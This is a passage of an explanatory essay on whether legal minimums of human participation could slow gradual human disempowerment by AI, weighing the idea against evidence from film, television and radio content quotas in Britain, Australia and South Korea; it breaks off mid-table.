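# Would Mandated Human Shares in AI-Saturated Markets Slow Gradual Human Disempowerment?

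## What is gradual disempowerment, and what is a mandated human share?

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people will lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over human roles in each. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). Earlier discussion of catastrophic AI risk mostly concerned deliberate misuse or a system that abruptly turns on its makers. Gradual disempowerment could happen without either, as companies, governments and individuals follow ordinary incentives and choose AI wherever it does the job better or more cheaply. Together, those choices would leave people with little say over what happens next.

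A mandated human share, one proposed way to slow gradual disempowerment, is a legal or contractual minimum of human participation in a market, a workforce or a decision process. Such a rule might require that people write a third of the songs on a streaming service, or that a human officer make every decision to refuse a loan. Governments and unions have long used similar minimums for other purposes, such as keeping domestic films in cinemas or crews at machines. Whether a mandated human share would slow disempowerment depends on where human influence comes from.

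### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues observe that large social systems serve people tolerably well, and give two reasons. People deliberately steer these systems by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because an economy or state that runs on human labour and thought has to keep people alive, educated and more or less willing to cooperate. This unplanned effect is implicit alignment. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more than voting, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

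The state is their clearest case. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues follow the historical sociologist Charles Tilly in treating this need as a main reason states became more responsive to the people they ruled. Even a dictatorship has to staff its police with people, who can refuse orders. Rentier states, which rely on oil or similar revenue instead of taxing their citizens, need those citizens less and can be less responsive to them.

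In the economy, the link is wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product, and most consumers have money to spend because someone pays them to work. In culture, the link is survival. A creed that ruined the people who held it tended to die out with them, which roughly limited how harmful a creed could become. That limit would no longer apply if AI systems can carry and spread ideas by themselves.

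AI weakens both the deliberate mechanism and the unplanned one. Strikers lose leverage over an employer who can run the same work on software. Elections continue, but a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less to lose by ignoring voters. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push everyone toward replacing people with AI. A firm that keeps close human oversight falls behind one that does not, and an AI system can be copied in an afternoon while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also pay payroll taxes and meet safety standards for human workers, but face few equivalent costs for machines. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a pressure that begins before any machine arrives. People stop training for occupations they expect to disappear, and the resulting skill shortage makes the machines more necessary.

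Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. Under relative disempowerment, people may stay rich or grow richer through investments or state transfers, while their part in economic and political decisions shrinks towards nothing. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which now produce more elaborate art and reach wider audiences than before but remain marginal in the countries around them. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to secure basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials, or because the supply chains that kept them alive are no longer profitable. Relative disempowerment is harder to notice, since output and living standards can rise while it happens. Several steps in the argument are open to dispute, especially the claim that being useful gives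 people influence.

### Limits on AI as stopgaps

Kulveit and colleagues consider limiting AI through rules that mandate human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI autonomy in particular domains, or restrict AI systems' ownership of assets and participation in markets. They also consider progressive taxes on AI revenue, partly to subsidise human participation in key sectors, and cultural norms that favour human agency. They do not list a numerical minimum of human participation, but it closely resembles several of these measures. If every piece of work counts as either human or AI, capping the AI share of a market is equivalent to setting a minimum human share.

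They do not expect much from such limits. Each limit sacrifices some of the value that AI would have produced, and the greater the loss, the more a company gains by evading the limit, either by breaking the rule or by complying on paper while still delegating the real authority to AI. A country that adopts costly limits alone may fall behind countries that do not, so that the strongest economies end up where people have the least power. They conclude that limits on AI influence "will likely serve mostly as stopgaps", though possibly important ones until there is a more robust solution.

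Kulveit and colleagues are reasoning from incentives here. They cite no past rule and no estimate of how fast evasion grows with cost, but the history of quotas can help supply both. Even if such rules are only a stopgap, one that works for fifteen years could be very useful if someone makes use of that time.

The idea has meanwhile reached human-resources consulting. According to SBAM's *Will Human Quotas be the Next Frontier in Workforce Diversity?* (2025), the advisory firm Gartner projected at an October 2025 symposium that laws in many of the largest economies could mandate "certified human quotas" by 2032. HRreview's *Ania Krasniewska on Human Quotas* puts the forecast at 30% or more of the world's top economies. It also reports that Krasniewska, a Gartner vice president, expects legislation to drive the change and thinks businesses may have to "prove they're doing it". The forecast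 is a sign that the idea is circulating, but not evidence that the laws will pass or that they would work. Neither account explains what a firm would have to prove, which depends on how a legislature writes the rule.

### The parts of a mandated human share

Any mandated human share has to specify what to count (hours, posts, titles, money spent, decisions), what total to measure it against, what threshold to set, and who checks compliance. The choice of total usually matters more than the threshold, though public argument tends to focus on the threshold.

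Suppose a country passes a law that people must do at least 40% of the claims work at every insurance company. One insurer settles 100,000 claims a month. Its AI system handles 90,000 small claims, which pay out $500 each on average, and its staff handle 10,000 hard ones, which average $9,000. A hard claim takes an employee three hours at $40 an hour. A small claim would take an employee fifteen minutes, but processing it with the AI system costs fifty cents. Whether the insurer complies depends on how the law measures claims work.

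| What counts, out of what total | Human part | Total | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims settled | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
| Hours the claims would take by hand | 30,000 | 52,500 | 57% |
| Money paid out to customers | $90 million | $135 million | 67% |
| Spending on claims processing | $1.2 million | $1.245 million | 96% |
| Claims that carry a person's approval, if a clerk clicks through the machine's batches | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100% |

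The same insurer is far below the minimum or far above it, depending on which total the law uses to measure the human share. The law requires more human work than the firm would have supplied anyway only if it uses the number of claims. With any other total, the insurer can comply without changing anything.

The spending version has a further oddity. Because the machine is so cheap, human wages dominate the bill almost however few people remain. Suppose the AI system improves until it can settle the hard claims too, still at fifty cents each. The insurer could then cut human work from 30,000 hours a month to about 830, the equivalent of five full-time employees, and still spend 40% of its processing budget on people. A share of spending protects least when machines are cheapest, which is when protection would matter most. (A rule that fixes the spending as a share of revenue behaves differently,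 since revenue does not shrink with the machine's price.)

Counting claims distorts the human share in a different way. If the insurer launches a line of tiny automated policies that brings in a million extra claims a month, the human share drops from 10% to under 1%, although nobody has lost a job or an hour of work. To comply, the company must hire people to settle trivial claims or drop the product. Whether that is a defect depends on the law's purpose. Someone worried about wages would call it waste, while someone worried about relative disempowerment might reply that growth on the machine side alone is the problem.

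A mandate must also specify which companies its share is measured across. A minimum could apply to each company or to the industry as a whole, and an industry-wide minimum would let one insurer run entirely on software if others made up the shortfall. The covered market, meaning the firms and channels a rule applies to, can also be smaller than the market in which people buy. If foreign insurers outside the rule have no human staff and win three quarters of the customers, a 40% human share at the covered companies is a 10% share of the whole market.

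The last part is checking compliance, which depends on the first part. An auditor can get the number of claims and the wage bill from company records, but it is harder to establish who actually settled a claim when an employee signs what the software drafted. The rule must define human work before anyone can check compliance, as Canada found when it wrote a human-only condition into its rules for broadcast content.

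### Presence, income, influence

A human share could "work" in three senses: people still take part (presence), they earn a living from taking part (income), or they can change what happens (influence). The insurer's clerk who clicks through batches is present and earns some income but has no influence on outcomes.

A rule slows disempowerment, on any of the three measures, if that measure is higher at a given date than it would have been without the rule. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule, and last year's figure is not a substitute for it. If a share falls from 60% to 40% under a quota, the quota has still succeeded if the share would otherwise have fallen to 10%. A share that holds steady is little evidence that the quota worked if it would have held steady anyway.

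A mandate slows the loss of human presence if the proportion of hours, posts, works or decisions that is human declines later or less steeply across the whole market, not just the part the mandate covers. This is the easiest test to pass because it is close to what the rule requires. Income should be measured both as people's real earnings and as their proportion of total income, since people can lose power in relative terms while their pay rises. Rising pay does not mean people are safe, either. In a simplified trajectory that Kulveit and colleagues draw, based on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages grow through the early stages of automation and then collapse before the last tasks are automated.

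Influence is the hardest to measure, and it is what the hypothesis is about. A workable test is whether a decision would change, or a service would halt, if the people involved objected or stopped work. Kulveit and colleagues suggest some indirect gauges: the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether people can follow it, and how well traditional democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. By this test, slowing disempowerment means lengthening the period in which people can still change decisions or halt services by refusing to cooperate.

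The case for a mandated share relies on implicit alignment, which depends on institutions needing people. But a binding quota, by definition, keeps people whom the firm would rather do without. The law can create a kind of need, since a strike would still shut down an insurer that may not operate without human staff, but that leverage lasts only as long as the state is willing to enforce the rule. Kulveit and colleagues likewise argue that when the state redistributes the gains from AI, people's economic security comes to depend on the state's good behaviour, just when the state has less reason to behave well. A quota also makes people more dependent on the state, though perhaps less so than redistribution, because workers keep skills and organisations that people living on transfers may lose.

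### One reading of the income test

In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits for US employees made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, which is all the income earned from economic activity, including profits (International Business Times, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, 2026). Employees are on course to receive less than half for 2026 as a whole, which would be the first such year since 1929. Their share was 49.5% in 1929, peaked at 58.4% in 1970 and fell to 51.9% by 2024, according to the official annual series *Shares of gross domestic income* (FRED, Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis).

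The share again depends on the total that pay is measured against. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gives a figure about three points higher for the quarter before, because the Bureau compares pay with the output of business alone and counts part of what the self-employed earn as pay. On either measure the share is at or near its lowest on record. That need not mean that workers earn less, since the share also falls when profits grow faster than pay, which is how International Business Times describes the fall. But real pay was not growing much in 2026. In *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, described second-quarter compensation after inflation as "flat to slight contraction".

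According to Daco, AI has so far contributed little to the widening gap between profits and pay, because the productivity gains behind it largely predate the AI boom. Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is consistent with this view. The labour share hovered around 63% through the late twentieth century and has been falling since the early 2000s. Researchers have studied technology, the rise of a few "superstar" firms and higher markups over cost as explanations. The fall since the pandemic follows the pattern of earlier business cycles. S&P Global (2026), however, names the growth of AI as a leading contributor since the pandemic.

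The New York economists have the most careful evidence of the three, but they did not test for the effect of AI, and their breakdown by industry stops in 2024, before the latest drop. They found that the post-pandemic fall in labour's share happened within industries, and that almost none of it came from activity shifting towards industries that employ fewer people. A quota on firms would therefore apply in the right place, but it might not address the cause. If a company keeps all its workers and raises its prices, labour's share of its income falls, and a minimum level of human participation would not prevent that.

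The long decline also complicates the starting point of the disempowerment argument. Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share of US output as remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century. But by the Bureau's measure, it has fallen about ten percentage points since the late twentieth century, mostly before AI could have had much effect.

### What film and radio quotas can stand in for

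No economy has had a broad human share for long enough to study the results. The closest equivalent with a long record is the content quota, which requires a minimum share of what cinemas screen, stations broadcast or services offer to be of a protected kind, usually domestic. Content quotas have the same four parts as a human share, and regulators have had decades to learn which totals are open to abuse. Content quotas also address a similar economic problem. An imported series has often earned back its cost at home, so its owner can sell another copy abroad for much less than a local producer needs to make something new. Human producers competing with AI face a wider version of this gap between the price of a copy and the cost of a person's time. One measure that Kulveit and colleagues propose for culture, the human-made proportion of widely consumed content, is calculated like a content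 quota, with "human" in place of "domestic".

That one-word change also weakens the comparison, because content quotas protect some people from competition with other people. When a national film quota fails, audiences watch foreign films instead, but people still write, act in and earn money from those films, so culture as a whole depends on people as much as before. No film quota has tested implicit alignment, because none has operated where the alternative was films made without people. Domestic quotas also do not exclude machines, so a station required to play French songs could fill the time with songs made by French software.

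Foreign studios release a finite number of films a year and have to pay their crews, while an AI system's output has no comparable limit and its cost keeps falling, so a threshold that was easy to meet one year may be ruinous a few years later. A regulator can also trace a film's nationality through passports and company registers, but has no such records of how much of a script a person wrote.

Content quotas are therefore good evidence on how firms respond to a minimum share, how they evade it, and what happens to the quantity and quality of protected work. This evidence covers presence and a fair part of income, but much less of influence. Better evidence on influence comes from rules that govern direct competition between people and machines, or that require a person to take part in a decision a machine could make alone.

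## Did content quotas keep domestic production alive?

Governments have used content quotas for about a century, but few quota changes allow a clean comparison of before and after. Three of the more useful ones are Britain's introduction of a film quota in 1927, South Korea's halving of its cinema quota in 2006, and Australia's removal of its children's television quotas in 2020 and 2021. In each case the first thing to check is output, or how much domestic work producers made. Output measures presence, since a film employs its crew even if nobody sees it. It doesn't measure viewership, on which quotas have a weaker record.

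### Britain introduces a film quota

The Cinematograph Films Act 1927 required British films to make up at least 7.5% of what distributors supplied and 5% of what cinemas showed, with the quotas rising in steps to 20%.

Even the initial quotas were demanding because British studios were making so few films. The Association of Cine-Technicians, a trade union, told the Departmental Committee on Cinematograph Films (1936) that at one point in 1925 only one major picture was in production in the British Empire. The trade minister, Walter Runciman, told the House of Commons that in the quota's first seven years, from April 1928 to May 1935, producers registered 1,017 long British films and 729 short ones (Hansard 1935). That is about 140 long films a year. Employment also rose. The union estimated that it could have recruited at most twelve studio technicians in early 1927, and by May 1936 it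 had nearly 1,000 members.

The union was not neutral. Its members depended on the distributors' quota, which some people in the trade wanted to cut or abolish, and the Act was about to expire. The starting point is also weak, because one quiet moment in 1925 doesn't show a year's output. But the increase is too large for a badly chosen starting point to explain. Even if British studios had been making 40 long films a year before the Act, the later average would be about three and a half times as high.

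A better objection is that sound arrived in British cinemas soon after the quota. Sound added new jobs to every film crew and may have made audiences keener on British voices, so it probably accounts for some of the growth in union membership. But sound does not explain why foreign distributors, most of them American, paid for British films they had little wish to show. The union complained that these companies treated the Act as a tax on their imports, and that one of them scheduled eleven days for each of its British productions. Many of the films were notoriously bad, but companies made them because the law required it.

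The growth is more striking because the rule for cinemas was fairly lenient. Runciman pointed out that cinemas could miss their quota without penalty if they could show that the available British films were unsuitable or too expensive. The distributors' quota therefore probably did more to raise output than the cinemas' quota.

### Australia drops its children's quotas

An industry that grows after a quota is introduced might have grown anyway. Removing the quota is a useful check, because output should fall if the quota was sustaining it.

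Until 2020, each of Australia's three commercial television networks had to broadcast at least 25 hours a year of new Australian drama for children. It also had to show 260 hours of children's programmes in total and 130 hours of Australian programmes for preschoolers. The government suspended these requirements in 2020 as an emergency measure during the pandemic, and dropped them from 2021. ACMA's *Compliance with Australian Content Standard and Children's Television Standards* (2021) gives the networks' output for the year of the suspension. (ACMA, the Australian Communications and Media Authority, is the broadcasting regulator.) These are the figures for the Sydney stations, set against what the rules would normally have required:

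| Requirement | Minimum | Seven | Nine | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian share of main channel, 6 a.m. to midnight | 55% | 71.2% | 73.8% | 66.8% |
| Australian programmes on other channels, hours | 1,460 | 4,465 | 2,457 | 2,056 |
| New documentaries, hours | 20 | 79.3 | 67 | 22 |
| New drama for adults, points | 250 | 254.9 | 181.7 | 234.1 |
| New children's drama, hours | 25 | 4 | 25 | 32 |
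| All children's programmes, hours | 260 | 87 | 267.5 | 261.5 |
| Preschool programmes, hours | 130 | 41.5 | 131 | 102.5 |

(The points for adult drama are hours multiplied by a factor of one to four, with the highest factors for films and mini-series.)

Nine broadcast exactly the required 25 hours of new children's drama, 131 hours of preschool programmes against a minimum of 130, and 267.5 hours of children's programmes against a minimum of 260. A network that made children's television because it was profitable would be unlikely to land so close to all three minimums. Nine probably made what the law required and stopped. Seven broadcast only 4 hours of new children's drama and a third of the normal total for children's programmes. The pandemic closed sets and must have disrupted some productions, but Nine and Ten met the requirement for new children's drama under the same conditions.

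The three commercial networks showed a combined 61 hours of new children's drama in 2020. For 2022–23, they reported no spending on Australian children's drama. That figure excludes the publicly funded ABC, which also commissions children's programmes, but it is about as clear a result as removing a quota could produce.

The general quota requires the main channels to be 55% Australian, and every network exceeded it by more than ten percentage points. Nine exceeded it by almost nineteen. On its secondary channels, Seven showed about three times the required number of Australian hours. Networks were making or buying plenty of Australian programmes for commercial reasons, so the government could probably have abolished the general quota without much effect. Compliance with the 55% rule is therefore weak evidence that Australian quotas succeeded. Better evidence comes from the other rule, which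 changed the same companies' behaviour in the same year.

A rival explanation for the collapse in children's drama is that children had already left for streaming services and YouTube by 2020, so networks that sell advertising had little reason to make programmes for them. This is surely why the networks wanted to stop, but it does not explain why they had waited. Children left gradually over many years, so without a quota we would expect the hours to have fallen gradually too, yet Nine was still at the legal minimum in 2020.

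In its last years, the quota kept writers, actors and animators in work on programmes that fewer and fewer children saw. The protected share of the schedule held steady, but the exposure share, the protected part of what children watched, was almost certainly falling. A supporter of the quota could reasonably say that the work was worth protecting anyway. But 25 hours in the schedule is not evidence that children were still watching Australian stories as much as before.

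### South Korea halves its screen quota

*The effects of protection in cultural industries* (Parc, 2016) describes two kinds of film quota in South Korea, which had quite different results. From 1966 the government allowed companies to import one foreign film for every three Korean films that reached the screen. Companies complied, and foreign films made up roughly a quarter of the titles shown each year. But the rule had little influence on what people chose to see. Foreign films sold an average of 62.3% of cinema tickets between 1965 and 1986, and never less than 51.1%.

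The import quota also revealed a weakness in any rule that fixes a ratio, such as a minimum share. The rule guarantees a certain amount of protected work only if the total doesn't shrink. As audiences stopped watching the cheap Korean films that companies made to earn import permits, companies made fewer of them and so could import fewer foreign films too. The whole market shrank while the ratio stayed the same.

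After the import quota ended in 1986, the main protection was a screen quota, which required cinemas to show Korean films on 146 days a year, or 40% of the time. In July 2006, during free-trade negotiations with the United States, the government cut this to 73 days. The timing is useful for judging the quota's effect because it was determined by trade policy rather than by the condition of the film industry, which was thriving.

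The quota cut at first appears to have done serious damage. Korean films accounted for 57.8% of tickets sold in 2005 and 63.8% in 2006, according to Korean Film Council figures in HanCinema's *Korean films take 60% share*. Screen Daily reported later Council figures of 50% for 2007 and 42.1% for 2008. HanCinema's *Korean Films Lose Momentum* reported that the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry blamed the quota cut, along with piracy and inefficiency.

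Parc thinks the quota cut had little to do with it, for two reasons. If producers had felt threatened, they should have made fewer films, but the number of Korean films kept following its earlier trend. And if cinemas had used their new freedom to replace Korean films with foreign ones, admissions to foreign films should have jumped, but Parc finds they were almost flat from 2008 onward.

The second argument is weaker than it looks, because 2008 is too late a starting point. The Film Council's figures imply that foreign films sold about 50 million tickets in 2006, 79 million in 2007 and 87 million in 2008. The 2006 count may cover fewer cinemas than the later ones, but the increase from 2007 to 2008 does not depend on it and happened while total admissions were falling. Much of the shift to foreign films had therefore taken place before Parc's flat stretch begins. The quota cut could explain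 this shift, but so could two bad years for Korean films that led audiences to choose foreign ones.

The Korean film industry probably did have bad years. The Korea Times (2008) reported that only 20 of the 102 Korean films screened in 2006 recovered their production costs from ticket sales. New production companies and venture capital firms had rushed in after a run of hits and made too many films. Most of those 102 films must have been financed before the quota was cut, so the cut cannot be why they lost money.

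The quota could still have mattered through investors' expectations. *Korean movie industry at a crossroads* (Yang, 2007) reported in March 2007 that the smaller quota was dampening investor sentiment and that the number of new projects was plunging. Parc also records a sharp fall in investment between 2006 and 2007, and attributes it partly to investors avoiding risk during radical changes such as the quota cut. These reports are some evidence against the conclusion that the cut had no noticeable effect. Still, investors had just lost a great deal of money and would probably have invested less under either quota.

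#### Quota, subsidy or investment?

The longer-running dispute is over what built the Korean film industry, and statistical studies have mostly found that the quota did not. *The Effect of Screen Quotas on the Self-Sufficiency Ratio* (Lee and Bae, 2004) found that production investment, box office revenue and national income predicted the domestic share of film markets, but screen quotas did not. (Parc wrongly lists this study among those that credited the quota.) *The Effect of the Korean Screen Quota System on Box Office Performance* reached a similar conclusion about individual Korean films, whose success depended on their budgets, their reviews and the number of screens they played on.

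These results are weaker evidence against the quota than they seem. A quota is supposed to work by getting domestic films onto more screens and making investors more willing to fund them. A study that holds the number of screens or the amount of investment constant excludes the main ways the quota could have helped, so finding no further effect doesn't show that the quota did nothing.

Parc attributes the boom to changes in the film business. Agreements with the United States in 1985 and 1988 let Hollywood studios distribute directly in Korea, which broke up a cosy arrangement between importers and producers. Conglomerates entered the industry in the early 1990s, learned to finance and market films as Hollywood did, and began to produce hits. The screen quota stood at 146 days through both the slump and the boom, so it cannot by itself explain the change. But Parc's evidence cannot rule out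 that the quota was a necessary condition, by guaranteeing the new entrants somewhere to show their films while they learned.

Subsidies are a less likely cause, because they mostly arrived after the boom had begun. Parc estimates that they were worth only 2% to 3% of the industry's value added from the late 1990s to 2006, compared with 30% to 65% in France in 2011. Messerlin and Parc add in *The Effect of Screen Quotas and Subsidy Regime on Cultural Industry* that even France's large subsidies did not make French films more attractive to French audiences.

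The quota seems to have stopped binding before the government halved it in 2006. Korean films were selling 58% of tickets under a rule that reserved 40% of days for them. The two shares aren't directly comparable, since a hit sells more seats per day, but the gap is wide enough that most cinemas were probably showing more Korean films than the law required. Halving a requirement that cinemas already exceeded should have had little effect. Parc's figures support this, showing that admissions to Korean films recovered strongly after 2009 with the quota still at 73 days. Over roughly the decade to 2013, most of which came after the cut, Korean films averaged 54% of the market.

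By 2008, however, the Korean share had fallen to 42.1%, close to the old 40% quota. Had it fallen slightly further, the old quota would have started to bind, but the new one would not. A quota that has no effect in good years may still protect an industry in bad ones, and the Korean government halved its quota in the industry's best year. The industry recovered before its share reached the old threshold, so nobody knows how much the old quota would have helped.

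The consultancy Frontier Economics (2024) goes further and says that the cut helped by introducing healthy competition and encouraging producers to concentrate on quality. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big American studios, publishes this report on its website. The recovery is equally consistent with the cut having helped and with it having made no difference.

### Comparisons across countries

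Single cases always leave room for some other cause, so several researchers have compared many countries at once. Their results conflict.

The most careful of these studies, *Pop Internationalism* (Ferreira and Waldfogel, 2010), uses over a million pop chart entries from 22 countries, going back as far as 1960, to estimate how much of each country's music consumption went to its own artists. Four of the countries (France, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had radio quotas for domestic music. After controlling for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide trends, Ferreira and Waldfogel found that a 40% quota was associated with a domestic share about 1.8 times as large (a rise of about 0.6 log points). A 30% share, for example, would become about 54%.

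They also checked whether radio quotas appeared to affect films, where they should have no effect, and found none. They then tested whether the domestic share had already been rising five years before each change they studied. This cast doubt on the apparent effects of local MTV channels and the internet, but not on the effect of quotas.

After a country introduced a quota, its music also did better abroad, where the quota did not apply, by about 0.39 log points. The gain at home was 0.36 log points larger, but this difference was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The quota may have built up an industry that could then export, and Ferreira and Waldfogel note that protected French music seemed to pass a market test in Belgium. But French music may have been getting more popular everywhere, in which case some of the rise at home would have happened without a quota. With only four countries,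 it is difficult to tell which explanation is right. In the working paper's summary, Ferreira and Waldfogel say that quotas may explain part of the rise in domestic music. They don't mention quotas in the abstract of the published version, *Pop Internationalism* (2013), though that abstract is also shorter.

For film, *Protective Trade Policy and Global Film Market*, Ren's 2011 doctoral dissertation, is the study most favourable to quotas. It covers 78 countries from 2000 to 2007 and compares six kinds of protection, including tariffs, subsidies and limits on foreign investment. Quotas had the best record. They were associated with better results on eight of the ten measures of a film industry's performance, including the number of films and their share of the home market, and the association lasted throughout the period.

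Quotas were also associated with more cinema screens and higher box office revenue, which is a reason for caution about crediting them with that success. It is hard to see why forcing cinemas to show domestic films would lead anyone to build more cinemas. More likely, countries with large film industries and keen audiences are more inclined to have quotas, perhaps because a large industry is better at lobbying for them. Ren's analysis controls for national income and population, but not for everything that affects interest in film.

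Ren also mentions Mexico, where annual production fell from 100 films to 4 after the country repealed its screen quota in 1994. If the repeal caused the drop, this is the strongest of the removal cases. But Mexico entered a severe financial crisis at the end of that year, which gave investors other reasons to stop financing films. The repeal also may not have lasted, since *Peer-to-peer file sharing and cultural trade protectionism* (Hervas-Drane and Noam, 2017) lists a Mexican quota of 10% of screenings.

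#### The studies that found harm

Two studies suggest the opposite. Katz and Jung, in a 2020 report for the consultancy Telecom Advisory Services, found that restrictive audiovisual policies were associated with 10% less film production per person between 2016 and 2018. Frontier Economics' *Stimulating Screen Production Investment* (2024), which Netflix commissioned, concluded that content quotas reduce broadcasters' investment in local content by 8.2%. Netflix is subject to such quotas in many countries and wants fewer of them, but the reason to reject the figure is Frontier's method rather than who commissioned the study.

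Frontier Economics' *The Relationship Between Content Investment and Policy* (2024), a technical annex, sets out the method. Frontier used an OECD index that scores how restrictive each country's broadcasting rules are, from 0 to 1. It did not compare broadcasters that face quotas with those that do not. The index combines 86 measures, including limits on foreign companies, copyright law and government control of broadcasters. Across 27 countries between 2018 and 2022, a higher score went with lower investment, with a coefficient of −1.455. Questions about quotas make up 5.65% of the index, and Frontier multiplied this share by the coefficient to get 8.2%.

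This calculation assumes that every part of the index does harm in proportion to its weight. Any other set of rules making up 5.65% of the index would also have "reduced" investment by 8.2%, even if those rules were unrelated to local content. Policies hardly changed over the five years, so the result also depends on differences between countries and has all the problems of Ren's results. The index is also a poor guide to which countries have quotas. Portugal has the lowest score of the 50 countries in the index, yet Frontier's main report lists it among the countries that impose both quotas and financial obligations on streaming services.

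Frontier's review of earlier research is more favourable to quotas than its headline finding. Frontier accepts that quotas sometimes increase the volume of local content, while raising costs and lowering quality. The studies may conflict partly because they measure different things. Ren counted films, Ferreira and Waldfogel measured what people bought, and Frontier measured what broadcasters spent. A quota that leads companies to make many cheap programmes instead of a few expensive ones could increase the number of titles while reducing total spending.

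### Domestic music without quotas

Domestic work can also do well without a quota. Ferreira and Waldfogel found that across 22 countries, domestic artists' share of music consumption fell to less than half by the mid-1980s, then recovered to almost 70% by 2007. Only four of those countries had radio quotas. The domestic share rose in France, which had one, but also in Sweden, Brazil and the United States, which did not. Quotas can therefore explain only part of the recovery.

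The recovery continued as the internet spread, though many people had feared the opposite. When listeners could easily get music from anywhere, they turned more towards music from their own country. Language probably helps, and so do concerts, since a local band can tour its own country every year. Music is also cheap to record, so a small country can produce enough to satisfy most tastes, which is much harder with films.

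For streaming, where most services have no music quota to meet, this evidence is encouraging but incomplete. The charts end in 2007, just before subscription streaming took off. They show that domestic music could gain ground online without protection when listeners searched for songs themselves, but not whether it holds that ground when software recommends the next song. Katz made a similar claim about video in a talk at Columbia Business School, arguing that streaming catalogues around the world are becoming more local mainly because services compete for local audiences, and that quotas on the number of titles have contributed nothing. Competition does give a streaming service some reason to commission local series, but many of the countries in question also have quotas, subsidies or both, so it is hard to tell how much of the shift is due to competition alone.

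Online distribution also makes quotas easier to avoid, because audiences can leave the covered market. Hervas-Drane and Noam modelled two countries whose governments restrict what commercial channels may import, in order to promote domestic work. In the model, once people can get foreign work through file sharing, the quota stops changing what they watch and wastes their time, because they have to search for work a broadcaster could have shown them. The model assumes that people have no preference for domestic work, which the music charts contradict, so it overstates how fast audiences would leave. The mechanism is still plausible, and Australian children seem to have left the covered market in a similar way.

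### When a quota changes output

All this evidence is hard to interpret because governments do not adopt quotas at random. Some adopt them because the domestic industry is failing, which makes quotas look useless in a comparison across countries. Others adopt them because a strong industry has lobbied for protection, which makes quotas look effective. Most quotas also hardly change, and those that do tend to change at the same time as trade agreements, subsidies or technology.

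The evidence least weakened by the lack of a comparison country is a company's output measured against its own legal minimum. When Nine broadcasts exactly the required 25 hours of children's drama, the quota is clearly affecting its decisions. When the same network fills 74% of its main channel with Australian programmes under a 55% rule, the rule is probably affecting very little. The cases mostly agree once they are sorted by whether the quota was binding, meaning that it made companies supply more than they otherwise would. Output rose in Britain, where the quota forced distributors to pay for films they did not want, and output of children's programmes collapsed on Australian commercial television when their quotas were removed. In Korea, where cinemas were already showing more domestic films than required, the industry recovered from its slump with the quota at half its old level. These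 cases support the conclusion that binding quotas raise or maintain the volume of protected work, so long as the total market does not shrink, and that non-binding quotas do little.

A mandated human share could start out having no effect and later become binding without anyone amending it. Suppose a government required people to write 40% of the songs on a streaming service at a time when they wrote 90%. The rule would change nothing, so companies would have little reason to oppose it. If AI-made songs then took over, the rule would begin to bind as the human share approached 40%, and companies would have much more reason to want it repealed. Australia's children's television quotas held new drama at the minimum until the government suspended them, and Seven's output fell to 4 hours in the same year.

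## How did companies get round content quotas, and what happened to quality?

A binding quota usually lets a company decide how to comply. For example, the company can schedule the protected work when few people are listening, or make it as cheaply as possible. Most such responses are legal. The quota counts something a regulator can easily measure, such as minutes of music or feet of film, and the company supplies the required number.

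### What the theory predicts

The audience for protected work can grow more slowly than its airtime even if every company follows the rule in good faith. *Cultural quotas in broadcasting II* (Richardson, 2004) models two radio stations funded by advertising, whose listeners differ in how much local music they like. Without a quota, one station plays 95% local music and the other 5%, and half of the music people hear is local. A quota forces the second station to play more local music. That station then suits people with mixed tastes better, so some of them spend less time with the first station, which now plays only local music. With a quota of about 62%, local music rises from 50% to 81% of what the stations play, but only to 74% of what people hear.

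Everyone in Richardson's model keeps listening to the radio. If some listeners left for streaming services, the gap between airtime and audience would be wider.

Perona (2010) argues in *How Broadcasting Quotas Harm Program Diversity* that a quota can also narrow the range of music on air. Each listener in Perona's model likes one genre and wants a mix of domestic and foreign songs within it. When a quota limits foreign songs, the station has to play more songs in total to keep that listener, because the extra domestic songs are a poor substitute for the foreign ones they replace. The day has a fixed length, so the station drops the genres with the fewest fans.

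Suppose a station plays 200 songs a day and can keep the fans of any genre by playing 14 foreign songs and 6 domestic ones, so it has room for ten genres. A 60% domestic quota limits it to 80 foreign songs a day. If fans will accept 10 foreign songs and 15 domestic ones instead, each genre needs 25 songs and the station has room for only eight genres. Domestic plays double from 60 to 120 a day, but the station no longer serves the fans of two genres.

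Kyle and Niu (2017), in *Strategic responses to cultural quotas*, describe a more favourable 2015 model by Richardson and Simon Wilkie, in which a mild quota leads record companies to sign more local bands. If the quota requires new music, the extra bands tend to concentrate in genres where foreign music is most common. The two models differ mainly because Perona assumes one domestic song per genre, so a station that needs more domestic music can only repeat it, while Richardson and Wilkie allow the supply of music to grow. Perona's result therefore probably describes the early effects of a quota better than the long-term ones.

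### Meeting a quota when few people are listening

None of these models includes the simplest way to reduce a quota's effect, which is to play the protected songs when fewer people are listening. Suppose a station broadcasts for 16 hours a day and must devote 40% of its music to protected songs. It has 100,000 listeners during four peak hours and 20,000 during the other twelve. It can meet the quota by playing 10% protected music at peak times and 50% the rest of the day.

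| | Hours | Listeners | Listener-hours | Protected share of music | Listener-hours of protected music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 4 | 100,000 | 400,000 | 10% | 40,000 |
| Other times | 12 | 20,000 | 240,000 | 50% | 120,000 |
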